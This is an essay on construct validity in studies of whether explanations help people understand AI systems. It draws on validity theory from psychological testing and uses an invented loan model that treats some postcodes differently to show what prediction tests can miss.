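# Construct validity in tests of how well people understand AI systems

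## How people's understanding of an AI system is tested

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that tries to show people why AI systems produce their outputs. Its researchers build methods that generate explanations, and some also test whether seeing an explanation helps a person understand the system. The result is usually a number, such as the share of questions the person answered correctly. Construct validity, a term from educational and psychological testing, is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading that number as a measure of understanding. The "construct" is the quality the testers want to measure, in this case understanding. Judging construct validity takes some knowledge of what the explanations look like and what people do in these tests.

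### Opaque systems and the explanations on offer

Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. But when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody knows at any precise level why it chooses one word over another. This is because engineers do not write the system's rules. They set up a model with a very large number of adjustable values, feed it examples, and let an automatic procedure change the values until the outputs are good. The finished model contains no written reasons for its outputs. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls the behaviour of general-purpose models "often difficult to predict,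 even for developers".

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish models simple enough for a person to read directly from all others. For the others, the only option is usually a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training.

In an invented example, a bank trains a model on its past lending decisions, and the model now approves or refuses each loan application. In effect, it approves anyone who earns more than £30,000 a year, unless their debts exceed half their income or they live in one of a few postcodes where the bank seldom lent. Nobody wrote these rules, and nobody who uses the model knows about the postcodes. The model refuses a woman who earns £24,000 and owes £2,000. The explanation she hears depends on what produces it (the explainer), which may be an algorithm, a language model, or the AI system describing itself.

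A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an application, it might show that income counted heavily against the applicant, debt counted slightly in her favour, and postcode had no effect. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe this as one of the most common kinds of post-hoc explanation. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. In an image, the parts are pixels, and the scores appear as a heatmap over the picture.

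A concept-based explanation describes a model's decision in terms of ideas broader than single entries on a form. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that match concepts people have words for. An applicant might learn, for example, that the model grouped her with people who have "a tight household budget". Researchers often don't define clearly what counts as a concept, which Moshkovitz and colleagues identify as a common fault.

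A written rationale explains an output in ordinary prose, such as "The applicant's income is too low to cover the repayments." Language models can write rationales for their own outputs and for those of other systems. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £6,001 more.

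All of these could be true of her case, and none would mention the postcodes, because hers did not affect the decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a specific decision (their example is also a rejected loan application), from global interpretability, knowing what patterns are present in general. A person can have many accurate local explanations and still not know some of the general patterns.

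### One study from start to finish

The explainee is the person who receives the explanation and then takes the test. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a fairly standard experiment with 335 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person worked with an AI that sorted cases into two classes using five facts about each case. Some people saw wines, with facts such as alcohol and sulphate content, while others saw patches of forest or adults whose income was to be classified. The screen called the classes "Label 1" and "Label 2" so that people couldn't rely on their own ideas of, for example, what makes a good wine.

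The researchers split people into three groups. One saw feature attributions, with bars showing how strongly each fact counted towards one label or the other. Another saw how important each fact was, but not which label it supported. The third saw no explanation.

Training consisted of ten cases. In each, participants guessed the AI's label from the facts alone, guessed again with the explanation on screen (unless they were in the no-explanation group), and then saw the AI's actual output. In the test phase, they made 18 predictions with the explanation available and 18 without it. Everyone completed both phases twice, making 72 test predictions each.

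In this kind of test, called forward simulation, people predict the AI's output for a given input. The score is the fraction of test inputs for which h(x) = f(x), where f(x) is the AI's output for an input x and h(x) is the explainee's guess. The score doesn't depend on whether the AI was right about the wine, so when the AI is wrong, an explainee gets the mark for predicting its mistake, not for giving the wine's true quality. The figure of interest is the average score of an explained group minus the no-explanation baseline, which is the score that comparable people reach without any explanation. Papers in the field often call what this measures simulatability.

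In general, people who had trained with explanations beat the baseline even on test cases without an explanation. Two details of the design affect how far this result can be trusted. The researchers turned away another 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display, so the scores describe only the two-thirds of volunteers who could already follow it. They also assigned only about one person in seven to the no-explanation group, because they mainly wanted data on how people reason with explanations and did not set out to compare the conditions directly. If random assignment matched the planned proportions, the baseline group had around sixteen people for each kind of data.

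Other teams use different designs, which changes what a score can mean. Baer and colleagues gave 200 people twenty training trials with feedback and twenty test trials without, on artificial curves overlaid with a heatmap. They compared heatmaps at four levels of accuracy but had no group without a heatmap. Their scores can therefore be used to compare good explanations with bad ones, or with chance, but they don't directly measure how people would do without a heatmap. The team did design the curves so that the relevant stretch would be hard to find by eye. An image study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) included a baseline group and a group that received an uninformative explanation, a map of whatever is eye-catching in the picture regardless of the classifier. The study included the second group because any explanation might make people pay closer attention. It also removed the explanations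 at test time, on the grounds that an explanation can leak information about the answer.

Instructions can also affect what a test measures. Participants in *VisionLogic* (2025) were told to focus on the AI's behavior, "not what you think is 'correct'". They could look back at the training examples during the test, so their scores depended little on memory. They were also told that anyone who saw no explanation image was in the control group. People who know they are in the control group may not try as hard, which would make the group that saw explanations look better than it should.

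Counterfactual simulation is similar to forward simulation but harder: people see one input with the AI's output, then predict the output for a changed input. Some researchers instead ask people to change the input so that the AI's output changes. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people do forward simulation and also a task in which they picked one fact about a wine or a mushroom and changed it as little as possible to flip the AI's answer.

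Many experiments with explanations have participants make decisions and never ask them about the AI. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants decided whether to accept a series of loan requests. Some had no help, and others saw an AI's prediction, either alone or with an explanation such as a rule or a set of similar applicants. A score on this task reflects how well a person decides with the AI's help, so someone could do well by following a good AI without understanding it.

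### With experts, with anybody, with nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed sorting these tests into three levels, which differ in who takes part and how close the task is to real use. Most later work still uses this classification.

In application-grounded evaluation, real experts do real tasks or simplified versions of them. For an AI that helps with diagnosis, doctors diagnose patients, and researchers check whether the explanations lead to better results, such as more errors caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task. For the invented bank, loan officers would work through real applications, and ideally someone would notice the postcodes.

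Human-grounded evaluation tests real people on a simplified task. Participants can be members of the public, which makes the studies cheaper and larger. Methods include forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, and asking people which of two explanations is better. The wine study is a human-grounded evaluation.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a property of the explanation as a stand-in for its quality, such as its brevity or its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what drives the AI's output). Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the kind of model or explanation in question works. Researchers have many properties to choose from. In a talk summarised by Stumpf, Teso and Daly in *Explainability in Focus*, Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposals for what to evaluate across 160 publications.

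The scheme depends on links between its levels. A faithfulness score is useful to a bank only if more faithful explanations help people in simple tests, and a simple test is useful only if its results carry over to loan officers. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed both links as open problems in 2017, and neither appears to have been solved. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, note that realistic studies with experts can give very different results from simplified ones. They also write that the field treats user studies as the gold standard, yet researchers reuse questionable protocols or invent their own, and their findings contradict each other.

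### How many papers test on people

Most papers on explainable AI don't report any study with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of academic literature. The search found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and the team kept the 253 whose title or abstract had wording that suggested tests with people, such as "human feedback" or "user interview". Three people scored each of these by hand and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 reported some kind of study with human participants, which is 54 per cent of the 237 and 0.7 per cent of all 18,254. Suh said the team, which works at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had expected 30 or 40 per cent.

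The 0.7 per cent figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms pair "human" or "user" with words like "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not with "study", even though researchers in this field usually call such work a "user study". The search would miss the abstract of Baer and colleagues' experiment, which had 200 participants. Suh and colleagues allow for such errors and point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7 per cent.

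Counts based on the papers themselves are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 11 per cent claimed a user study, while 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. At a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference in 2025, the share with user studies was nearer 20 per cent. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of a sample of only 25 answers, and the questions covered what papers claim, not the quality of the studies. An older review by Nauta and colleagues, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), found that a third of papers offered only anecdotal evidence. According to Suh and colleagues, it also found that one in five tested with users. The share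 depends on which papers are counted, but between a tenth and a fifth seems a fair guess for the main AI conferences. The share is higher at human-computer interaction venues, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out.

A study with people may also not test understanding. Among the 128 papers that passed, Suh and colleagues found 13 that did not report how many people took part and several that relied on two or three experts. Many evaluations amounted to asking participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles and sorted the ways researchers had measured explainability with users into six categories. The wine study looks strong compared with a yes-or-no question or a panel of two experts, because it had 335 people, a separate baseline group and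 a score that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

### A good score on the loan model

Suppose researchers put the invented loan model through a study of the same design. An explainee trains on ten applications with feature attributions. Income has the longest bar on nearly all of them, so she soon forms the rule that the model approves people who earn over £30,000 and refuses everyone else. Say that in every hundred ordinary applications, the model refuses six people for their debts and four for their postcode, though all ten earn over £30,000. Her rule then predicts the other ninety correctly. If the group without explanations averages seventy, the researchers will correctly report a gain of twenty points.

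A participant who learns from an explanation that income settles most loan applications has learned something true. But she does not know that two people with the same earnings and debts can get different decisions because they live in different postcodes, and the test is unlikely to expose this. If it has eighteen applications drawn at random, there is a 48 per cent chance that none is a postcode case, and if one did appear, she would lose only one mark. She could not tell a refused applicant why a neighbour across the postcode boundary got the loan, or warn the bank that its model treats some districts differently. Yet she scores twenty points higher than people who saw no explanation. It is therefore unclear what a rise in score after an explanation measures.

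## What it means to understand an AI system

The participant who learned that the loan model approves people who earn more than £30,000 can predict nine decisions in ten, but she knows nothing about the postcodes. Whether she understands the model depends on the definition of understanding, and researchers in explainable AI haven't agreed on one. Some define it by what a person can do, others by the person's mental picture of the system. Philosophers have asked how the parts of such a picture need to fit together, and how much of it can be false, for it to count as understanding.

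### Abilities

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) define understanding in terms of abilities, partly because a tester can observe what people do but not their mental states. They draw six abilities from work in philosophy, psychology, education and other fields, and illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants.

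| Ability | What it involves | With the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing what an output or display stands for | Reading a long bar as a fact that counted heavily in the decision |
| Assessing | Judging when something about the system is inadequate | Noticing that something is wrong when the model refuses a debt-free doctor on £70,000 |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | Saying in advance that the model will refuse someone on £24,000 |
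| Intervening | Acting on the system to reach a goal | Telling an applicant how much debt to pay off, or retraining the model without postcodes |
| Explaining | Giving the causes of an output, or describing how the parts work together | Telling an applicant that her postcode, and not her income, led to the refusal |
| Designing | Specifying the parts of a system and how they meet its requirements | Writing out a lending system that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness |

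Training another opaque model on the same data would not count as designing, because the person who trained it couldn't specify how it works.

The abilities run roughly from easy to hard, with intervening and explaining on the same level, but Speith and colleagues allow for exceptions. For example, someone might explain a decision correctly but not know enough about lending to judge whether it was reasonable. Speith and colleagues also don't think everyone needs the harder abilities. An applicant may only want to predict whether she will get the loan and to know what to change if the model rejects her application.

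By this definition, the participant has several of the abilities, but only for some applications. She can usually tell a low earner why the model refused him and what he would have to earn. She would predict the wrong decision for someone earning £45,000 in one of the excluded postcodes, and would have no useful advice for them.

One objection, which Speith and colleagues take from the philosopher Krishnan, is that abilities result from understanding but don't constitute it. A loan officer might understand the model but explain it badly. Another objection is that people can fake an ability, for instance by repeating an explanation they haven't taken in. Speith and colleagues answer that they want a definition researchers can use, and are not trying to settle the nature of understanding. They also argue that parroting isn't explaining, and that a tester can detect it by asking people to rephrase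 the explanation or to predict what the system would do in a range of changed cases. That seems right, but it makes the definition depend on how well the test distinguishes an ability from an imitation of it.

In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. Native English speakers use "I am eating" and "I eat" correctly without being able to give the rule, while a learner may know the rule but get stuck in conversation. Similarly, an experienced loan officer might sense which applications a model will refuse but be unable to say why. Buschmeier and colleagues think extreme cases like this are rare, because deep know-how usually needs some comprehension. They also note that comprehension can only be observed through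 abilities, so a tester who accepts their definition must still set tasks.

### Mental models

In psychology, a mental model is a representation of how a person understands an event, process or system. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman and colleagues defined it as basically the user's understanding of the AI. In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), they widened the definition to include the user's task, goals and current situation. Under the wider definition, a loan officer who knows all the AI's rules but doesn't know that a colleague reviews every refusal has an incomplete mental model.

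Researchers have to infer people's mental models from what they say, draw or predict. Hoffman and colleagues propose judging mental models on whether they are correct, comprehensive, coherent and useful. One way to measure how comprehensive a model is is to break an expert's account into separate statements and count how many also appear in the user's account. An expert's account of the loan model might contain three statements, covering the income threshold, the debt exception and the postcode exception. The participant's account includes one of these, so she scores 33 per cent, although she correctly predicts 90 per cent of decisions. The scores differ because the count gives every rule equal weight, while a prediction test weights each rule by the number of applications it decides. A bank that worries about discrimination may care most about the postcode exception, even though it decides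 only four applications in a hundred.

Studies have also found mismatches between different measures of understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite one in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They therefore recommend using more than one method.

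Mental models also differ in what they represent. A person can understand lending (the domain), this bank's model (the AI), or how to read feature attributions (the explanation method), and a gap in any of these can lower her score. Someone who knows lending will guess that a model refuses low earners before seeing any of its decisions. Someone who sees no bar for postcode on one applicant's chart may conclude that the model ignores postcodes. She has misunderstood the explanation method, because the chart covers only that one application.

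Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied how well people knew the domain. They showed 96 English speakers an AI's readings of handwritten numbers, some in familiar Arabic numerals and some in Kannada, an Indian script. Each reading came with three similar images from the AI's training data as an explanation. With the Kannada numbers, people took longer and found it harder to tell correct readings from incorrect ones. The explanations were of the same kind and the AI was about 96 per cent accurate on both scripts, so the most likely cause is that people didn't know the script. A test of assessing can therefore measure knowledge of the domain as well as knowledge of the AI. The wine study partly avoided this problem by using neutral class labels.

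Ford and Keane also describe earlier experiments by Kenny and colleagues with the familiar numerals. People who saw example-based explanations still recognised the AI's mistakes as mistakes, but judged them to be less wrong than people without those explanations did. The examples may have helped people see why the AI made those mistakes, or may just have made the wrong answers look plausible.

### Connected knowledge and useful falsehoods

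A person can hold three true beliefs about the loan model without seeing how they are connected. Suppose an applicant earns £32,000 and owes £17,000. The model refuses him because his debts exceed half his income. If he gets a raise to £35,000, half his income is £17,500, so the model approves him. Someone who had memorised the rules separately might say the raise makes no difference, since his income was already over £30,000.

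Many philosophers think that understanding requires a grasp of such connections. Fleisher (2022) draws on several of them in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. On his account, a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it that contains information about causal patterns, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another. To grasp the explanation, she has to accept it and be able to use and manipulate that information. Fleisher treats this as sufficient for understanding but leaves room for other routes.

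Buschmeier and colleagues, by contrast, treat the difference between knowledge and understanding as marginal. For a tester the difference can be large, because the person who would get the raise wrong can still correctly answer "Does the model take debt into account?" In practice, Buschmeier and colleagues come close to Fleisher, since they hold that asking people to recall facts cannot assess their understanding. They would instead look at whether people can use their knowledge flexibly in unfamiliar situations.

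Philosophers also disagree with some critics of explainable AI about whether a partly false account can give understanding. This matters because many explanations are simplifications. The attribution method LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of an input and runs the original model on each one. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original input. The formula works quite differently from the model and sometimes gives a different output. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, conclude that explanations of this sort give only "ersatz understanding".

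Fleisher replies that scientists use false models all the time. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as though its molecules did not interact. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it accounts for their interactions, but students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. Ignoring the interactions makes the law easy to use and signals that they hardly matter in ordinary conditions. Fleisher argues that LIME's formulas can help in the same way, by leaving out most of what happens inside a model so that people can see the pattern they care about.

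This is a good answer to the claim that simplified explanations can never give understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation does. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered in the same decision. Physicists also know the conditions in which the gas law fails, whereas the participant doesn't know that her income rule fails in certain postcodes. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, counts knowledge of a system's limits as part of a good mental model. By that standard, she would understand the system better if she knew where her rule fails.

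Telling people everything an explanation leaves out is impractical because, as *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) points out, the list would be long enough to overwhelm them. Explanations can be made more accurate by following the model closely, but *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of tools for spotting fake reviews, warns that users may find such explanations opaque or arbitrary.

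### Which behaviours, inputs, users and purpose

None of these definitions is specific enough to test on its own. Speith and colleagues criticise the proposed European AI Act for appealing to "sufficient understanding", because what is sufficient depends on who needs to understand which aspect of a system, and why. A tester also has to decide which inputs a person's understanding must cover, because LIME's account of one application may not hold for very different ones, even if it holds for similar ones.

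How much an explanation can add depends on its purpose. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help. Explanations improved people's decisions about which hotel reviews were deceptive, but offered little beyond what people could already work out for themselves when judging whether a text was positive or negative.

For the loan model, a bank might set this target:

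- Behaviours: whether the model approves an application, which of the applicant's income, debts and postcode led to the decision, and what change would reverse it.
- Inputs: any complete application from the area where the bank lends, including those from high earners in the excluded postcodes.
- Users: loan officers who know lending but have no training in machine learning.
- Purpose: to give refused applicants the true reason, and to warn the bank if the model treats districts differently.

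The participant's 90 per cent looks much worse against this target, because she gets every refusal of a higher earner wrong. A test without such cases would have construct underrepresentation, meaning that it would leave out an important part of what it is meant to measure. An applicant's target could be much narrower, covering only her own application and the changes she could realistically make to it, and one accurate counterfactual explanation might be enough.

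Krishnan suggests skipping understanding and checking directly whether a system meets the final goal, such as fairness. But a good outcome can come about for the wrong reason. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give the example of an explanation that increases trust merely by making an output look justified. If complaints to the bank fell after it introduced explanations, its officers might be giving applicants the true reasons or false ones that sound convincing. Speith and Langer therefore want researchers to evaluate the explanation, the understanding and the final goal separately.

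### Whether prediction is enough

If accurate prediction amounted to understanding, forward simulation would be the only test anyone needed. The best argument for this view starts with accounts that predict nothing. For example, the claim that a loan model "weighs up each applicant's overall circumstances" is empty because it fits any decision the model could make. Understanding the model should make some difference to what a person expects it to do.

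The argument is stronger if the predictions have to cover every possible application. A person who got all of them right would correctly predict the decisions for pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. By predicting the decision for each amount of debt repaid, she could work out how much an applicant needs to pay off to be approved. It is hard to name a fact about how the model treats applicants that she could not work out.

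The best argument against equating understanding with prediction is a lookup table. Suppose a table gives the decision a bank's lending model would make for every combination of income, debt and postcode. With incomes and debts in whole pounds up to £100,000, it would need about ten billion rows for each postcode. Someone who looked up each application would predict perfectly and might never notice that the model has an income threshold. The bank already owns the equivalent of this table, because anyone who can run the model can find out what it will decide. If being able to do that counted as understanding, nobody who could run the model would need an explanation of it.

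A defender of prediction can reply that the table makes the predictions in this case and the person only reads them out. Nobody can memorise ten billion rows, so a person who correctly predicts the decisions on new applications without help must have found some pattern. That is fair, but it may be the wrong pattern. Fleisher mentions an image classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Someone who thought it used the animals' appearance would predict its answers correctly as long as the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't, but would be wrong about a photo of a husky in snow. Experiments have also found that people who predict an AI accurately often name the wrong rule.

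Prediction therefore seems necessary for understanding, if it includes rough predictions and predictions about what a change would do. Whether it is sufficient depends heavily on which inputs the test uses. A high score shows that a person's rule agrees with the model on the tested cases, which is weak evidence of understanding if several wrong rules would agree with it too. Some abilities also go beyond prediction. An officer who predicts every refusal may still be unable to judge whether it is acceptable to refuse people because of where they live. The bank could use predictions on carefully chosen applications to test whether officers know what the model decides and which changes would reverse its decisions. The test would also have to ask officers for the reason behind each refusal, because they will have to explain it to the applicant.

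## Validity theory and what it asks of a test

Like understanding, qualities such as intelligence and anxiety cannot be observed directly. Psychologists and educational testers use test scores to judge them, so they have argued for more than a century about what those scores show. Their theory of validity helps researchers work out what else they need to know before treating a score as a measure of understanding.

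### From criteria to constructs

For the first half of the twentieth century, testers mostly judged a test by its agreement with a criterion, an outside measure they already accepted. An employer could give applicants a block puzzle and later check whether the high scorers did better work. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that a test is, in a very general sense, "valid for anything with which it correlates".

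This approach fails when testers have no criterion they trust. No outside measure settles how anxious a person is, or how well a loan officer understands a model. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses such cases. Cronbach and Meehl had served on an American Psychological Association committee that divided validity into types. Criterion validity meant agreement with an outside measure, and the committee split it in two by whether testers took that measure at about the same time as the test or later. Content validity meant that the questions fairly sampled some defined set. Construct validity, the committee's new type, was for qualities that no criterion or set of questions fully defines.

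Cronbach and Meehl describe a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". It gets its meaning from a theory, which they call a nomological network, that connects it to other qualities and to things people can observe. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating can stop there. But if she says the test measures proneness to anxiety, she needs more evidence, because a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. Her case would be stronger if high scorers' friends also rated them as tense, and if the scores were unrelated to career aims.

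A theory of what it means to understand the invented loan model has the same kind of consequences. Officers who understand the model should expect different decisions for two applicants who differ only in postcode, and they should be able to tell a refused applicant the true reason. If high scorers on a prediction test can do neither, the test is probably measuring something other than understanding.

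Cronbach and Meehl also mention a close precedent for forward simulation. Many psychologists had defined empathy as the ability to predict, after briefly observing another person, how that person would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so they were not evidence of skill at reading a particular person. A judge who assumed that everybody gives conventional answers could score well without noticing anything about the individual. Likewise, someone who assumes that all banks refuse low earners will predict many of the loan model's decisions. A no-explanation baseline removes much of this problem, since both groups bring the same assumptions. But an explanation might still change how people guess, for example by making them expect more refusals, without teaching them which applications the model refuses.

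### One kind of validity

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in his report *Validity* (1987) and in a chapter two years later that the separate types of validity were all part of construct validity. Comparing scores with a criterion and checking the choice of questions both help to establish what a score means, so he counted them as evidence for a single judgement.

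*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) explains that validity is a judgement about what scores mean and the actions people base on them, not about the test itself. Scores depend on who takes the test and in what setting, as well as on the questions, so the same test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. A test with eighteen random loan applications may be enough to show that someone knows what usually decides an application, but it can't show that she would notice unequal treatment of postcodes.

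The professional standards for testing in the United States now take the same view. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) traces the change partly to the courts. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select people for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black employees, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to performance in those jobs. The court wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The company could no longer justify using the tests just by showing that they measured intelligence.

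### Two ways a score can mislead

Messick groups the threats to validity into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as a loan test does if it has no postcode cases. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick thinks both are present in every assessment, so a tester has to ask how serious each one is.

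Underrepresentation can distort research even when nobody uses the scores to make decisions about people. Shepard gives the example of a study of reading lessons that teach only phonics, the matching of letters to sounds. The study can't evaluate those lessons fairly if its "reading test" covers phonics and vocabulary but not comprehension. A comparison of explanations can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a test of how well people understand the loan model consists almost entirely of income cases. People who see an explanation that mentions only income score 90 per cent. People who see one that describes all three rules find it harder to apply and score 88 per cent. The first explanation would be rated better even though it leaves out the postcodes.

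Construct-irrelevant variance can make scores too high or too low. Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers them, as when the prose in a history test is so hard that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. A colour-blind participant might misread red and green bars on a feature attribution chart and so predict the wrong decision. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores. Messick describes two sources: clues in a question's format that point to the answer, and material that some people already know, such as a reading passage they have seen before. If an explanation stays on screen during the test and its longest bar points towards "refuse", people can read the answer off the chart. People who already know ordinary lending practice can also score higher because of that knowledge.

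Which influences count as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. The same applies to the ability to read attribution charts. The wine study excluded people who couldn't follow its display, which makes sense if the researchers want to know what people learn from charts they can read. But a bank that plans to give the charts to all its officers would want those people in the sample, because its plan could fail if some officers can't read the charts.

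### Six questions for an explanation test

Messick divides the evidence for construct validity into six aspects. He means them as a way to check that an argument has no important gaps, not as six new types of validity. In *High Stakes* (1999), the US National Research Council framed similar points as questions about school tests, and the same questions can be asked about a test on the loan model.

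| Aspect | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test applications cover all the model's rules, in sensible proportions? | A list of the kinds of application that the model treats differently, with a count of each kind in the test |
| Substantive | Do people reach their answers by using what they know about the model? | Recordings of people thinking aloud as they predict, or the time they spend on each kind of application |
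| Structural | Does the method of scoring fit the way the knowledge is organised? | Separate scores for income, debt and postcode cases, and a reason for any way of combining them |
| Generalizability | Would people score about the same on other applications, on another day, and would other people? | A second test with new applications a week later, and a repeat of the study with working loan officers |
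| External | Do the scores agree with other signs of understanding, and not with unrelated abilities? | A high correlation with the accuracy of the reasons officers give for refusals, and a low one with reading speed |
| Consequential | What happens when the bank acts on the scores, and do any harms come from faults in the test? | Records of false reasons given to applicants, traced back to what the test left out or wrongly rewarded |

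On content, Messick wants the tasks in a test to be relevant and representative, with more weight on whatever matters most. He suggests judging what matters by what people do in the field or by what separates experts from everyone else. For the loan model, these two approaches lead to different tests. A random draw from the bank's applications reflects an officer's ordinary work, so it would include few postcode cases. But an expert on this model differs from a beginner mainly in knowing about debts and postcodes, so a test of expertise would include many more postcode cases.

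A tester has to know what the material includes before choosing what to test. School testers can consult a syllabus, and employers can study the job, but people who test explanations often work with a model whose rules nobody knows. Some researchers avoid this problem by building artificial data in which they control what the model has to rely on, as Baer and colleagues did with their curves. They can then be fairly sure that the test covers the right things, though it is less clear that their results would hold for a real lending model.

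The structural question matters because almost every study reports a single total score. Messick points out that a total lets good performance on some skills make up for poor performance on others. The participant with the income rule has a high total, but if the researchers scored each rule separately, she would get full marks for income and none for debts or postcode.

Evidence on the substantive question could show why she got her marks. If she says aloud "over thirty thousand, so yes" each time, the researchers learn what her rule is and where it will fail. If another person says "a bank wouldn't lend to him", his correct answers come from what he knows about lending. Cronbach and Meehl thought watching people work was one of the best informal ways to find out what accounts for differences in scores. It also takes little effort, since a dozen recordings might be enough to show that many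 people are not using the explanation at all.

### From a score to a decision

Gathering evidence on all six aspects of validity could take a research team years. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that testers had far more guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence than on which kinds they needed in a particular case. He proposed that they start with the conclusion they want to draw from a score, write down the steps that lead to it, and look for evidence on the steps that need it.

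Shepard summarises his example of a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college has to assume that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right algebra, and that the remedial course teaches it. Less obviously, it also has to assume that students with high scores would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first. Otherwise the college should send everyone to the remedial course.

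Suppose the bank wants to use a prediction test to decide which officers can oversee the loan model. One officer predicts 16 of 18 decisions correctly. The bank's argument would run like this:

1. **Observed score:** she got 16 of 18 applications right, or 89 per cent.
2. **Expected score:** she would get about 90 per cent right on any large set of similar applications.
3. **Understanding:** she knows how the model treats applicants, including what led to a decision and what would change it.
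4. **Fitness to oversee:** the bank can rely on her to give applicants true reasons and to report unequal treatment.

Estimating the expected score from the observed score is mostly a matter of statistics. If a person's long-run rate of correct answers is p, her score on n randomly drawn applications typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 0.9, that is about seven percentage points with 18 applications and 3.5 with 72. The bank can make this error as small as it likes by asking more questions, as long as the applications it draws are like those the officer will see at work.

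The weakest step is the one from the expected score to understanding. More questions of the same kind don't strengthen it, because an officer who knows only the income rule would still average 90 per cent after a thousand applications. To defend this step, the bank has to rule out other ways of reaching the same score, such as an incomplete rule, general knowledge of lending, or an explanation that reveals the answer. That would take different evidence, including postcode cases and the officer's own reasons for the decisions she predicts.

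The step from understanding to fitness can fail too, since an officer who understands the model perfectly may have no time to check its decisions or no authority to overrule them. But for this step the bank can observe the reasons she gives applicants and the problems she reports. If the bank sends high scorers straight to work, it also makes a version of the assumption about remedial algebra, namely that further training would not make them better at the job. This is false for the officer with the income rule, because a single sentence about postcodes would help her.

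Scott Marion, a specialist in educational assessment, wrote in the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022) that Kane's approach had done more than any other part of modern theory to help people carry out validation. He also warned that testers can make their network of claims so complicated that they never start. Shepard advises researchers who can run only one or two studies to test the most important claims rather than just collect whatever data are easiest to get. For research on explanations, that would usually mean putting less effort into recruiting extra participants and more into checking whether high scorers know what the researchers think they know.

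### Comparing several measures at once

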